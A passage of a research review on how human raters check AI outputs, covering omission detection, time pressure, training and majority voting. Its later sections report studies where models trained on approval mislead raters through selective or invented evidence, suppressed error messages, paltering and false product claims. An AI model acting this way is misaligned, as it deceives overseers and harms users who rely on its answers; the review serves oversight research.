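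In place of gold labels, the researchers judged whether AI marks improved the ratings by using ratings that people had made by reviewing a set of human marks, either their own or a colleague's. Translators who started from AI marks generally agreed with these ratings more than translators who started without any marks, and took no longer. This is indirect evidence of better ratings, because an error overlooked by both the translators who started from AI marks and the people who reviewed human marks would not lower their agreement.

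More accurate highlights may not help much more than less accurate ones. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), translators corrected machine translations with no highlights, with one of two kinds of automatic highlight, or with highlights on words that earlier translators had changed. The last kind was meant as a best case, but its results differed only modestly from those of the automatic highlights. No kind of highlight consistently made translators faster, though each condition had only three translators per language, and their speeds varied widely. The study also included 13 planted explicit errors, such as reversed numbers and negated statements.

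Zouhar's interface lets translation raters mark omissions by adding the word "[MISSING]" to every translation, which they can highlight if something has been left out. In one published example, the source text describes a person who hates "classes on fine arts and literature". The German translation leaves out the classes, so the person seems to hate art and literature. The rater moved a mark to "[MISSING]".

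This works well in translation because almost everything in the source should appear in the output. A summary has to leave things out, so marking an omitted source word would help the rater little unless the missing fact was also identified. Neither Zouhar and colleagues nor Riley and colleagues report separate detection rates for omissions.

Zouhar and colleagues also propose saving almost a quarter of the cost by skipping passages that the AI leaves unmarked. Translators added no marks to 88 percent of these passages, which could mean that the passages contained few errors or that the translators looked less carefully when they saw no marks. Skipping these passages has the same weakness as routing, since no rater would see an omission the AI missed in them.

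### Breaking answers into claims

Highlighting can also help raters compare two answers, as they do in RLHF. *DxHF* (2025) tested a display that breaks both answers into claims, shows the more relevant claims more prominently and links similar ones. Raters can select a keyword to see every claim about it from both answers (*Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, 2026). In a study with 160 participants, the display raised the accuracy of their preferences by an average of 5 percent and added 18 seconds to each comparison.

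The display links similar claims, which could make it easier to notice a fact that only one answer mentions. But the reported accuracy is for choosing the better answer, so it does not show whether raters noticed more omissions. Showing relevant claims more prominently is also risky, because if the question is whether the drug works, a program might treat a side effect as less relevant and make it fainter.

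### Marks on the source

Hardy, Narayan and Vlachos (2019), in *HighRES*, tested highlights in the source document. They asked ten crowdworkers to mark up to 30 important words in each of 50 BBC news articles, and combined the marks into a heat map, with darker colours for words that more people had chosen. Other crowdworkers used the highlighted article to score summaries from 1 to 100 on whether "all important information is present in the summary". This question is about omissions, but raters gave an overall impression instead of listing what was missing.

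Three people scored each summary with the highlights and three scored it without them. In the table, "variation" is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their average, so a lower number suggests closer agreement.

| Summary by | Score without highlights | Score with highlights | Variation without | Variation with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 41.0 | 50.0 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Second model | 39.2 | 44.4 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
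| BBC journalist | 52.5 | 56.8 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The highlights widened the gap between the two models from 1.8 to 5.5 points, which would make it easier to tell which model covers the important content better. They also made every kind of summary seem more complete. Without highlights, raters may have marked summaries down for leaving out minor details, but the highlights may also have led raters to ignore important facts that nobody had highlighted. Hardy and colleagues did not plant any omissions, so we can't tell which scores were more accurate.

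The paper concludes that highlights improve agreement, but this may result from how it measured agreement. Its measure divides the spread of scores by their average, so it falls whenever scores rise, even if the scores are just as far apart. Multiplying the measure by the average score roughly recovers the spread in points, which was at least as large with highlights as without for all three kinds of summary.

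Choosing what to highlight was difficult. Agreement between the people who marked the articles averaged only 0.19, not far above chance. Together, the ten people marked about 38 percent of the average article. The heat map shows this disagreement, which a single person's highlights would hide. A summary's wording could not influence their choices, just as it could not influence a fact list drawn up in advance.

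Highlighting throughout the source could help raters find more omissions than the quotations that Saunders and colleagues attached to critiques, because it doesn't depend on a critic noticing the omission first.

### When the evidence favours one side

Retrieved evidence can be selective. Suppose an answer says a migraine drug works, based on a new trial, but omits an earlier, larger trial that found no benefit. The assistant shows the rater three accurate quotations from the new trial and also leaves out the earlier one. The rater sees that the answer matches the quotations and approves it, perhaps with more confidence than if they had seen no evidence.

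This could happen without intent to deceive. A search for "migraine drug reduces attacks" is likely to return pages that make that claim. An assistant that has already reached a conclusion may then select the quotations that support it.

Jain and colleagues did not deliberately test one-sided evidence. Their assistant searched for both supporting and contradicting information, and raters could open the full search results to see what it had not quoted. However, the quotations shown came from a run that had reached the AI's final verdict, so they probably leaned somewhat towards it. When the verdict was wrong, raters who saw only the evidence did no worse than those without help. This is mildly reassuring, but it covers only about 110 sentences, too few to rule out a loss of several points. The researchers also say they did not check whether the evidence was sound in these cases.

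Si and colleagues offer a closer comparison, though the gaps in their evidence were accidental. For 18.5 percent of the claims, the ten paragraphs did not include every sentence needed to judge the claim. Raters who saw the paragraphs were much less accurate on these claims than on the others. Raters who saw only the claims did not have this drop in accuracy, which suggests that the missing evidence caused at least part of it. Raters who saw the paragraphs were also more confident in their wrong answers than raters who saw ChatGPT's explanation.

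One rater accepted the false claim that the Bee Gees toured eleven times, even though the evidence paragraphs mentioned only a couple of tours and said nothing about eleven. When evidence is incomplete, it is hard to tell whether a claim lacks support because it is wrong or because the search missed something.

Showing raters arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance in both experiments. But the model then has to argue for the wrong side too, and it may invent facts to do so. When Si and colleagues asked ChatGPT to defend a false claim about a baseball manager's place in the all-time rankings, it repeated the wrong rank as if Wikipedia supported it. Using quotations that a program has checked word for word against their sources avoids this problem, as long as the assistant looks for evidence on both sides.

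A fairly simple experiment could test whether showing raters one-sided evidence is worse than showing them none. Researchers could take answers for which they know the evidence on both sides and split raters into three groups. The first group would see quotations for and against each answer, the second would see only the supporting quotations, and the third would see no quotations. One-sided evidence would be worse than none if the second group approved more misleading answers than the third.

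## Do more time and more training help?

More time helps raters a great deal when it lets them read a source they could otherwise only skim. Beyond that, extra time seems to help less, because raters often stop before they have found everything. Practice also seems to make raters more accurate, but short courses and general warnings about AI have helped little. The studies in this section cover wrong answers, bugs and bad advice, and none reports separately how many omissions people found.

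### Reading a story in 45 seconds

The clearest comparison of how well people do with and without a time limit comes from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading test built for language models. It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25 percent right.

In the timed version, readers could study the question and its options without a time limit. They then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords and 5 more to choose an answer, and they got 48.2 percent right. In the untimed version, readers read the whole text and answered 20 questions about it in about 50 to 60 minutes. Their answers matched the gold label 91.2 percent of the time. Both versions drew on the same pool of 45 crowdworkers, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain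 the gap.

The gap is probably larger than it would be with ordinary questions, because writers earned a bonus for questions that most timed readers got wrong and most untimed readers got right. The untimed readers' answers also helped to set the gold labels, which inflates their score. This effect seems minor, because the majority answer of three new readers, who had no part in setting the labels, was right on 93.5 percent of a sample of 367 questions.

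Untimed readers spent only about three minutes per question, including the time to read the text and answer three more questions about the quality of each item. Their main advantage was having read the whole text. At 250 words a minute, a reader gets through about 170 words in 40 seconds. Untimed readers read the text once to answer 20 questions. Developers could save time by giving a rater several outputs about the same source in a row.

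The timed readers also knew from the question what to look for, whereas raters looking for omissions don't have that help. A rater would think to search the trial report for "faint" only if they already suspected that the summary had left out fainting.

### Time with the source and time with the output

Finding omissions requires reading most of the source, while checking an output's claims does not. More time to read the source should therefore help raters find omissions more than it helps them find errors.

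The difference is large for long documents. In Bedi and colleagues' study, the notes for each discharge summary averaged 359 sentences, and the summary about 36. If a sentence has 20 words and the rater reads 250 words a minute, the notes take about 29 minutes to read and the summary 3. A rater with ten minutes could read the summary and then either search the notes for several of its claims or read at most a quarter of the notes. With twenty minutes, the rater could read almost three fifths of the notes. If the omitted facts are spread evenly through the notes, the rater could come across at most the same share of those facts.

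Extra time with the output should help less, since rereading Summary B of the migraine trial won't reveal the fainting. It may still help a rater decide whether a missing fact matters. When an answer comes without a source, the rater can also use the time to think about what a good answer would cover. The rater would need separate time to search the literature for the earlier trial with contrary results.

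These are inferences from how the tasks work. Pang and colleagues' study comes closest to testing them, but its readers answered questions about a text rather than judging a summary of it.

### Unhurried raters still stop early

A longer time limit does not help raters who believe they have finished, as happened in Saunders's experiment with summaries. In the CriticGPT study by McAleese and colleagues, contractors spent a median of about fifty minutes per review and still caught fewer planted bugs than the models.

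A bonus can make raters slow down but may not make them much more accurate. Jain and colleagues offered some of their raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got 80 percent right. These raters took longer over each sentence. On the 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence, unaided raters were less than 2 points more accurate with the bonus, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

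The bonus may have helped more with difficult items. On sentences the AI had misjudged, which people also found harder, unaided accuracy rose from about 61 to 67 percent. The p-value was 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and this was one of many comparisons, so the result needs repeating.

Many rating experiments impose much tighter time limits, such as the three to ten minutes per item in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Unhurried raters might find more omissions and errors than the raters in those studies did.

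### Time pressure when an AI gives advice

A hurried rater who has an AI assistant may just agree with it. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues tested this with logic puzzles in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023). Participants played doctors who used a list of symptoms and rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a wrong one 20 percent of the time, and one that worked but treated fewer symptoms the remaining 20 percent of the time.

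Some participants saw the advice at the start of each puzzle, while others saw it only after giving a first answer, which they could then change. To create time pressure, the researchers showed a 60-second countdown on each puzzle, but participants could continue after it reached zero.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between periods with and without the clock. The table leaves out a fourth group, which saw a mix of the three arrangements. Accuracy is the average score, where the best medicine counts as 1 and the partly effective one as 0.5.

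| When the advice appeared | Clock | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy | Followed poor advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 63 | 0.58 | – |
| Never | Yes | 41 | 0.59 | – |
| At the start | No | 48 | 0.74 | 51% |
| At the start | Yes | 39 | 0.72 | 56% |
| After a first answer | No | 65 | 0.75 | 37% |
| After a first answer | Yes | 56 | 0.75 | 42% |

The last column gives the share of cases in which people chose the AI's medicine although it was not the best. Swaroop and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it also counts people who would have made the same mistake alone.

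People worked faster with the clock and were about as accurate as before. They followed poor advice slightly more often, but for the group that saw advice at the start, the difference could be due to chance. Once people had worked with the clock, they stayed fast after it disappeared, so the periods without it were not a fair measure of unhurried work. Similarly, raters who have learned to hurry because they are paid per item may keep hurrying when a developer gives them more time.

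In the second experiment, 316 people worked either with the clock throughout or without it. This time, pressure clearly made people follow poor advice more often when they saw it at the start (p = 0.008). Under pressure, they also followed it more often than people who had given a first answer before seeing any advice. Their overall accuracy was similar, presumably because good advice made up for bad.

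The partly effective medicine resembles an omission because checking the symptoms it treats reveals no problem. People notice its weakness only if they ask which symptoms it leaves out. Swaroop and colleagues expected people to accept this advice more readily than a plainly wrong medicine, because they could verify that it worked. But their over-reliance measure combines the two types of advice, so the published rates do not show whether time pressure makes incomplete advice especially hard to reject.

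Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier experiments with mixed results. In one, people with more time relied more on their own knowledge and less on the AI's recommendation. In another, time pressure could raise or lower reliance, depending on the task and on which stage of the decision the researchers hurried. In a study of clinical annotation, people spent longer on items where the AI's suggestion was wrong but were still less accurate on them than on the others. They may have sensed a problem without being able to resolve it.

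### Choosing raters

Developers can improve a group of raters by choosing better people, instructing them, giving them feedback on items with gold labels, or letting them practise. Many projects combine several of these, which makes it hard to tell what worked.

Pang and colleagues selected their readers with a test. Crowdworkers read a passage of about 3,000 words and answered ten questions, two of them deliberately ambiguous. To pass, they had to answer nearly all the clear questions correctly, recognize at least one of the ambiguous ones, and accept at least half of the clear ones as clear. The last two requirements roughly checked detection and false alarms. Only 45 of 148 people passed. Those who failed did not go on to the main task, so the study does not show how much the test improved accuracy.

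A developer could build a similar test by mixing sound summaries with ones that have planted omissions. A test with only wrong figures would select people who are good at checking claims, but they might be no better than others at noticing omissions.

Some people also seem consistently more inclined to accept an AI's advice. In Swaroop's second experiment, those who followed poor advice most often in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten. Among people who saw a mixture of arrangements, the less reliant half were more accurate with the AI than either unaided people or the AI alone, but the more reliant half were not. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that developers could identify over-reliant raters early by including a few items on which the assistant is known to be wrong.

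Testing raters only on items where the assistant is right could hide such differences. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. To establish trust, the first 10 suggestions were correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

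| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most and least experienced groups differed in accuracy by less than 3 points when the suggestions were correct and by almost 26 when they were wrong. Even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong. The suggestions came from the researchers, not a working AI system, and real systems may make different kinds of errors or make them less often.

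In a small simulation with risk estimates from a language model, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* likewise found that more advanced radiology trainees had far lower odds of automation bias, meaning undue acceptance of a machine's advice, than less advanced ones (odds ratio 0.09). At that ratio, if half of the less advanced trainees' decisions showed the bias, about 8 percent of the more advanced trainees' decisions would. The study had only about 20 trainees, so the true effect could be much smaller, and the researchers say that it needs confirming in a larger group.

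These studies compare doctors with other doctors, and none has experts and crowdworkers check the same model outputs. Expertise should matter most for omissions when there is no source to read, because raters must then rely on their own knowledge to judge what is missing. But the physicians in Biro's study had the relevant training and still missed about two thirds of the flawed drafts, so raters who know what a text should contain may not check for it.

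### Instructions, courses and warnings

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues tested whether brief training helps people recognize machine-written text. Untrained people did no better than guessing when they tried to tell human writing from text by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The researchers tried three kinds of training: detailed instructions, annotated examples, and pairs of human and machine texts. The best result was 55 percent accuracy, against 50 percent for guessing, and the improvement was not significant across the kinds of text they tested. The study is mainly of historical interest, because recognizing a machine's style is different from finding its mistakes and newer models write differently. It does show that brief training may have little effect even when it targets one narrow judgement.

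More recent courses teach people how language models work and where they fail. A short lesson may make people more suspicious without making them better at telling good advice from bad. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* reports that people who took such a lesson accepted wrong advice about as often as before but rejected correct advice more often. Raters who responded the same way would raise more false alarms without catching more errors.

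Longer courses do not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. About 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician, a publication for doctors. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

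Physicians given sound advice named the right diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for physicians given wrong advice in half their cases. If the second group did as well as the first when the advice was sound, they were right in only about 62 percent of the cases with wrong advice.

The trial shows that trained physicians can still be misled, but it does not measure the effect of the training, because every participant had received it. It also does not fully separate the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of right advice, because no group worked without ChatGPT. Its main score could have reflected some omissions in the physicians' own reasoning, because it covered the evidence they gave for and against each diagnosis, but this evidence was only one part of the score.

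Warnings about particular cases look more promising than general ones. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial with 72 physicians who had also had AI training. They saw advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with planted errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each piece of advice, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour based on the average rating given by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 percent interval 1.4 to 13.9).

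The general cautions in Jain's experiments did not prevent over-reliance. A warning that varies from case to case at least shows people where to spend their time. But the trial tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so we can't tell which one helped.

The traffic light is also an AI judgement, so it will fail where the models behind it fail, and LLM judges often miss omissions. A rater who saw a green light beside Summary B might be less likely to open the trial report than one who saw no light.

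### Feedback on known answers

There is little evidence that training raters on items with gold labels, and telling them when they are wrong, makes them better at checking model outputs. Pang and colleagues cite two projects that collected difficult language data from crowdworkers and had good results with long training and repeated feedback. But both projects also selected their workers strictly, and the workers were producing or labelling data, not looking for flaws in a model's answers.

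Feedback on a missed omission would have to name the missing fact. A rater who approves Summary B and learns only that the verdict was wrong may recheck the figures, while one who learns that the summary should have mentioned fainting might look for side effects next time. The gold labels must also be accurate. If the experts who set them overlooked an omission, a rater who reported it would be marked wrong and might stop reporting omissions.

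Developers also use items with known answers to monitor raters. Every batch of ten questions in Pang's timed task included one that a reader could answer quickly by searching. Readers got 83.8 percent of these right, which showed that most readers were trying. These hidden checks catch careless raters, but raters learn from them only if they see the results.

### What practice seems to do

Pang's timed readers improved with repetition. Their accuracy rose from 39.5 percent in the first round to 58.4 percent in the last, although the time limit stayed the same. Pang and colleagues think the readers developed better ways of searching the text. The researchers also raised the pay after the first round and removed a few weak workers, which may account for some of the gain. But the writers were getting feedback on how to make their questions harder, so the readers' skill may have grown more than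 their accuracy did.

Jain and colleagues saw a similar rise in a task much closer to rating. Unaided raters judged 75.1 percent of the 1,918 sentences correctly in the first wave and 82.7 percent in a later wave with raters from the same pool. On the 280 difficult sentences, unaided accuracy rose from 67.3 percent in the second wave to 74.1 percent in the third.

Practice is a plausible cause, but the researchers did not randomly assign some people to practise and others to wait. Many participants had returned from earlier waves, and the more capable or motivated ones may have been more likely to return. Some had also worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks in the meantime, which might have taught them more than Jain's task did. In the third wave, people could take part in several conditions, so some unaided raters may already have learned from seeing the assistant's work.

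Whatever the cause, these better raters no longer gained from the assistant. The search results and quotations that had raised accuracy in the second wave now made no measurable difference. Showing everything, including the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1 percent for raters working alone to 70.0 percent. That was about the same as the 69.8 percent that less practised raters had achieved in the second wave with the same display minus the confidence score. A developer who has tested an aid on new raters may therefore need to test it again once they have gained experience.

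Checking single sentences may also be poor practice for finding omissions, because raters never have to consider what the answer leaves out.

### Longer reviews or more reviewers?

A developer with money for more rating time can also spend it on more raters. In Jain's first wave, the raters' majority verdict was right for 80.6 percent of the sentences, compared with 75.1 percent for individuals. (An appendix gives 84.7 percent for the majority.) Taking a majority therefore made up much of the difference between these raters and the more practised individuals of the third wave.

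The same rule can make omissions harder to catch. Suppose three raters work independently, and each notices a particular omission 30 percent of the time and wrongly flags a sound summary 10 percent of the time.

| Rule for flagging a summary | Omission detected | Sound summary flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's verdict | 30% | 10% |
| At least two of three raters flag it | 22% | 3% |
| Any of three raters flags it | 66% | 27% |

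The majority rule detects fewer omissions than a single rater, because it discards the verdict of any rater who notices an omission the other two missed. If one flag is enough, detections more than double, but so do false alarms. The developer could then ask another rater to check each flag against the source. This takes much less time than another full reading, because the rater already knows which fact to look for.

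## Are flaws harder to find when outputs are trained to win approval?

Training a model on raters' approval can leave it with flaws that raters are less likely to notice. The argument for this is strong, but the best-known experiment had faults in its training setup, and nobody has measured the size of the effect in ordinary RLHF. The most direct evidence on omissions comes from simulated shopping advice, where a model trained on approval made more statements that were true but misleading.

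The argument only requires raters to miss some kinds of flaw more often than others. Suppose a model writes 800 summaries, and raters approve 90 percent of the sound ones, 40 percent of those with an explicit error and 70 percent of those with an omission. These rates are invented, since no good measurement shows that people miss omissions more often than errors. Suppose also that each round of training keeps only the approved summaries.

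| Rounds of training | Sound | With an error | With an omission | Share flawed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 50% | 45% |
| 1 | 360 | 80 | 140 | 38% | 41% |
| 2 | 324 | 32 | 98 | 29% | 37% |

The summaries improve on average, but raters detect a smaller share of the remaining flaws. The detection rate falls because omissions, which are harder to detect, now make up three quarters of the flaws instead of half. The raters are as careful as before, and the model has not learned any new way to persuade them. Real RLHF adjusts the model instead of discarding its outputs, but it also makes omissions a larger share of the remaining flaws.

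### A rater who sees only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical version of this argument. In their model, the rater has only partial observability, as with the robotic hand, and forms a belief about what is out of sight. The rater then compares two outputs by their expected value under that belief:

probability of choosing the first = σ(β × (expected value of the first − expected value of the second))

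Here σ is the same function as in the reward model's loss, and β measures how consistently the rater picks the option that seems better. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything, so it trains the model to maximise apparent value instead of true value.

The gap between the two can go in either direction. If an output is worth 0.2 and the rater thinks it is worth 0.9, the overestimation is 0.7 and the underestimation is 0. Averaged over all of a model's outputs,

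apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

Suppose one model has the highest true value, another has the highest apparent value, and neither is best on both measures. The second model has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the first, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. It must therefore cause more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation deceptive inflation. They call the decrease in underestimation overjustification, meaning that the model sacrifices true value to make its good work visible.

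Their example of deceptive inflation is a software assistant that tries to install two packages. The second installation fails, but the assistant has suppressed the error messages, so the log doesn't show the failure. A rater who reads the log can't tell whether the installation failed or the assistant never tried it. If the rater thinks a hidden failure is unlikely, RLHF trains the assistant to suppress errors.

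An omission fits this model well, because the rater sees the summary but may not read the source. Suppose a short summary is worth 1 if nothing important is missing and 0 if it omits a serious side effect. A longer summary that reports the side effect is worth 0.8, because readers dislike the extra length. A rater who thinks Summary B of the migraine trial has a probability q of omitting a serious side effect values it at 1 − q. If q is below 0.2, the rater prefers Summary B to the longer summary that mentions fainting, and training will favour the omission.

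Making raters more suspicious also has a drawback. If q is 0.5, a short summary seems worth only 0.5 even when the trial found no side effects. The model can then earn more approval by overjustifying, which means adding details to show it has left nothing out even though the short version would serve readers better.

A developer could try to correct for what raters don't see. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes works if the developer knows the rater's beliefs exactly. In four small simulations where standard RLHF failed to find the best behaviour, a corrected version found it in three, once by luck. In other cases, the ratings don't contain the necessary information. A rater who never opens the trial report will give Summary B the same score whether or not anyone fainted. Collecting more such ratings won't help, but showing the rater the line about fainting would.

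The proof concerns models that maximise apparent value perfectly, and it does not predict how large the problem will be in practice.

### More wrong answers approved

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, reports the main experiment with human raters, which covered two tasks. In the first, a model read a story or article from QuALITY, the reading test described earlier, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem from APPS, a collection of programming exercises with automatic tests.

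The researchers trained small models, with about 7 billion parameters each, against three kinds of reward:

- For one question-answering model, the reward came from a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions.
- For another, it came from a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.
- For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem. In a pilot study, people had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own.

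The raters were 35 experienced readers hired through Upwork, a freelancing site, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. They had 3 minutes to judge an answer, with the passage available, and 10 minutes to judge a program, which they could run. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | All verdicts that were wrong, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before → after RLHF |
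|---|---|---|
| Questions, QuALITY verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, the share of wrong outputs that raters approved rose by 24.1 percentage points for QuALITY and 18.3 for programming (the paper's summary writes these as percentages). The relative increase was about 60 percent in both cases. The researchers compared only problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase does not come from a change in which problems it failed. The models' correctness barely improved after RLHF.

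A drop in rater effort does not explain the result. Raters used the full three minutes for answers from both models and spent slightly longer on programs from the model trained with RLHF (558 seconds against 540). When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, those models' wrong outputs misled raters far less often.

In some misleading answers, the trained model quoted only fragments of the passage that supported a wrong answer. Even raters who checked the quotations had difficulty, because the quotations were real and the raters would also have had to find the evidence against the answer elsewhere in the passage. In other cases, the model invented evidence. One rater agreed with an answer about open-access publishing because of the made-up statistics it cited.

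After RLHF, incorrect programs passed the raters' own tests more often and were harder to read. One passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set, compared with 58.3 percent for the earlier model's program. These programs often worked on simple inputs but failed on cases the rater had not thought to try.

Wen and colleagues give examples of these patterns but do not count them. Raters gave only an overall verdict on correctness, so the study does not show how much of the increase came from selective evidence and how much from invented evidence or faulty reasoning.

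### Faults in the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training was much less ordinary than it seemed. Neither reward model for the question-answering task was given the passage, so they had no means of checking the answers and arguments they scored and could reward only what sounded right.

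The model in training saw little of the passage either. The code cut each passage from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to 482. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, it judged that 86 to 89 percent of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to settle the question. Without that information, a model can learn to argue persuasively for a guess but not to answer correctly. In a rerun of the original setup, the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

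Chandna and colleagues then corrected the Chatbot Arena version of the experiment. They gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training, which required a newer model that could read longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose during training to more than 70 percent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50 percent, about the same as guessing.

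To see how much the missing text mattered, they restored it and kept the other changes. They were looking for accuracy that fell while reward rose. The model learned little, and this pattern no longer appeared. The missing text therefore explains much of the lost accuracy, but the original pattern also depended on the older model or its instructions. This test would not detect a model that became more convincing while its accuracy stayed flat, which is closer to what the original paper claims.

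Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the corrected model's remaining wrong answers are easier or harder for people to detect than before. This matters because, as the invented example showed, a model can make fewer mistakes while raters miss a larger share of them.

The programming task had milder faults. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The critics did not rerun this task but said they would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the result.

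The original researchers replied that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack time to check a long text. They also pointed out that many developers shorten texts to save computing power, and that they themselves never rewarded or instructed the models to deceive people. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

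Human raters did approve many more wrong outputs from these trained models, and the critics do not dispute those figures. But the claim that standard RLHF has an effect of this size remains unsupported. For question answering, the experiment is better evidence of what happens when the reward does not depend on the source at all. Such a reward cannot penalise a summary for leaving out something in the source. A developer's own training resembles this setup more closely when its raters read less of the source.

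### True statements that mislead

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured a category closer to omission, called paltering, which means using literally true statements to mislead. In the paper's example, an assistant says an investment fund has historically shown strong returns but leaves out its high risks. Depending on what is missing, this kind of omission is either a missing caveat or selective evidence.

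The models came from an earlier study, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Each model advised a shopper who wanted a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. The model could see the products' features, though some were unspecified, while the shopper had to ask about them. Another language model played the shopper and chose the conversation it preferred from each pair before learning whether the purchase was suitable. The training therefore used simulated approval, not ratings from people.

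On the shopping task, paltering rose by 57.8 percent (probably percentage points) after training, while the share of responses with the highest satisfaction rating rose to more than 80 percent. Paltering rose much less on tasks outside the training, by 7.9 percent on a broad set of advice scenarios and 4.1 percent on political questions.

Explicit errors increased too. When the assistant had information that a product lacked the requested feature, it claimed that the product had it in 11.8 percent of cases before training and 67.9 percent after. When the feature was unspecified, the rate of such claims rose from 20.9 percent to 84.5 percent. Training on approval therefore increased both omissions and false statements, neither of which the simulated shopper could check.

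Liang and colleagues also tested whether the model had become confused about the facts. They estimated its belief from the probability it gave to "true" in a multiple-choice question, and compared this with what it told the shopper. Their index of indifference to truth is

index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

An index of 0 means the claims follow the model's beliefs exactly (or reverse them exactly, as in consistent lying), and 1 means the two are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after training. Training changed the model's estimates of the facts less than it changed how faithfully the model reported them.

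Paltering was also linked to worse choices by shoppers after training than before. The value of a choice was −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one. With other kinds of misleading language held constant, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after. For claims made without evidence, the loss hardly changed, from 0.58 to 0.53. These associations don't show that paltering caused the losses, since it may have become more common in cases where no suitable product existed.

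The labels are less reliable than the size of these effects suggests. A language model decided which responses contained paltering. In two checks with 1,200 and 300 participants, people agreed about the four kinds of misleading language only slightly more often than chance (agreement scores of 0.03 to 0.18). The model matched the majority's verdict in 70 to 90 percent of cases. If people can't agree on whether a true statement misleads, a single rater's verdict will be a poor training signal.

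The earlier study also tested 200 people on ten shopping scenarios. Half used an assistant trained on approval given right after the conversation. The other half used one trained on approval given after the simulated shopper had learned something about the outcome.

| | Trained on immediate approval | Trained on approval after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
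| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally at first, although one led them to much worse choices. Their first ratings of the assistant trained on immediate approval did not correlate significantly with the value of the choice. These participants could not look up a feature, so they were in a worse position than a rater with a source document. The study also did not include the model from before either kind of training, so the comparison shows the benefit of waiting for the outcome more clearly than the harm of RLHF.

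Letting raters see the outcome could help with omissions because they wouldn't have to notice what was missing. A patient who relied on Summary B and then fainted would know that it had left out something important. Developers can't wait for such outcomes, and it would be wrong to cause them. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate them, but a simulation reveals an omission only if it includes the missing fact.

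### Models told or tuned to persuade

A developer can also make an output persuasive on purpose. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) was an early test of this. The researchers told models to "respond authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", or to sound cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the outputs, and the researchers themselves annotated 300 examples for each type of error.

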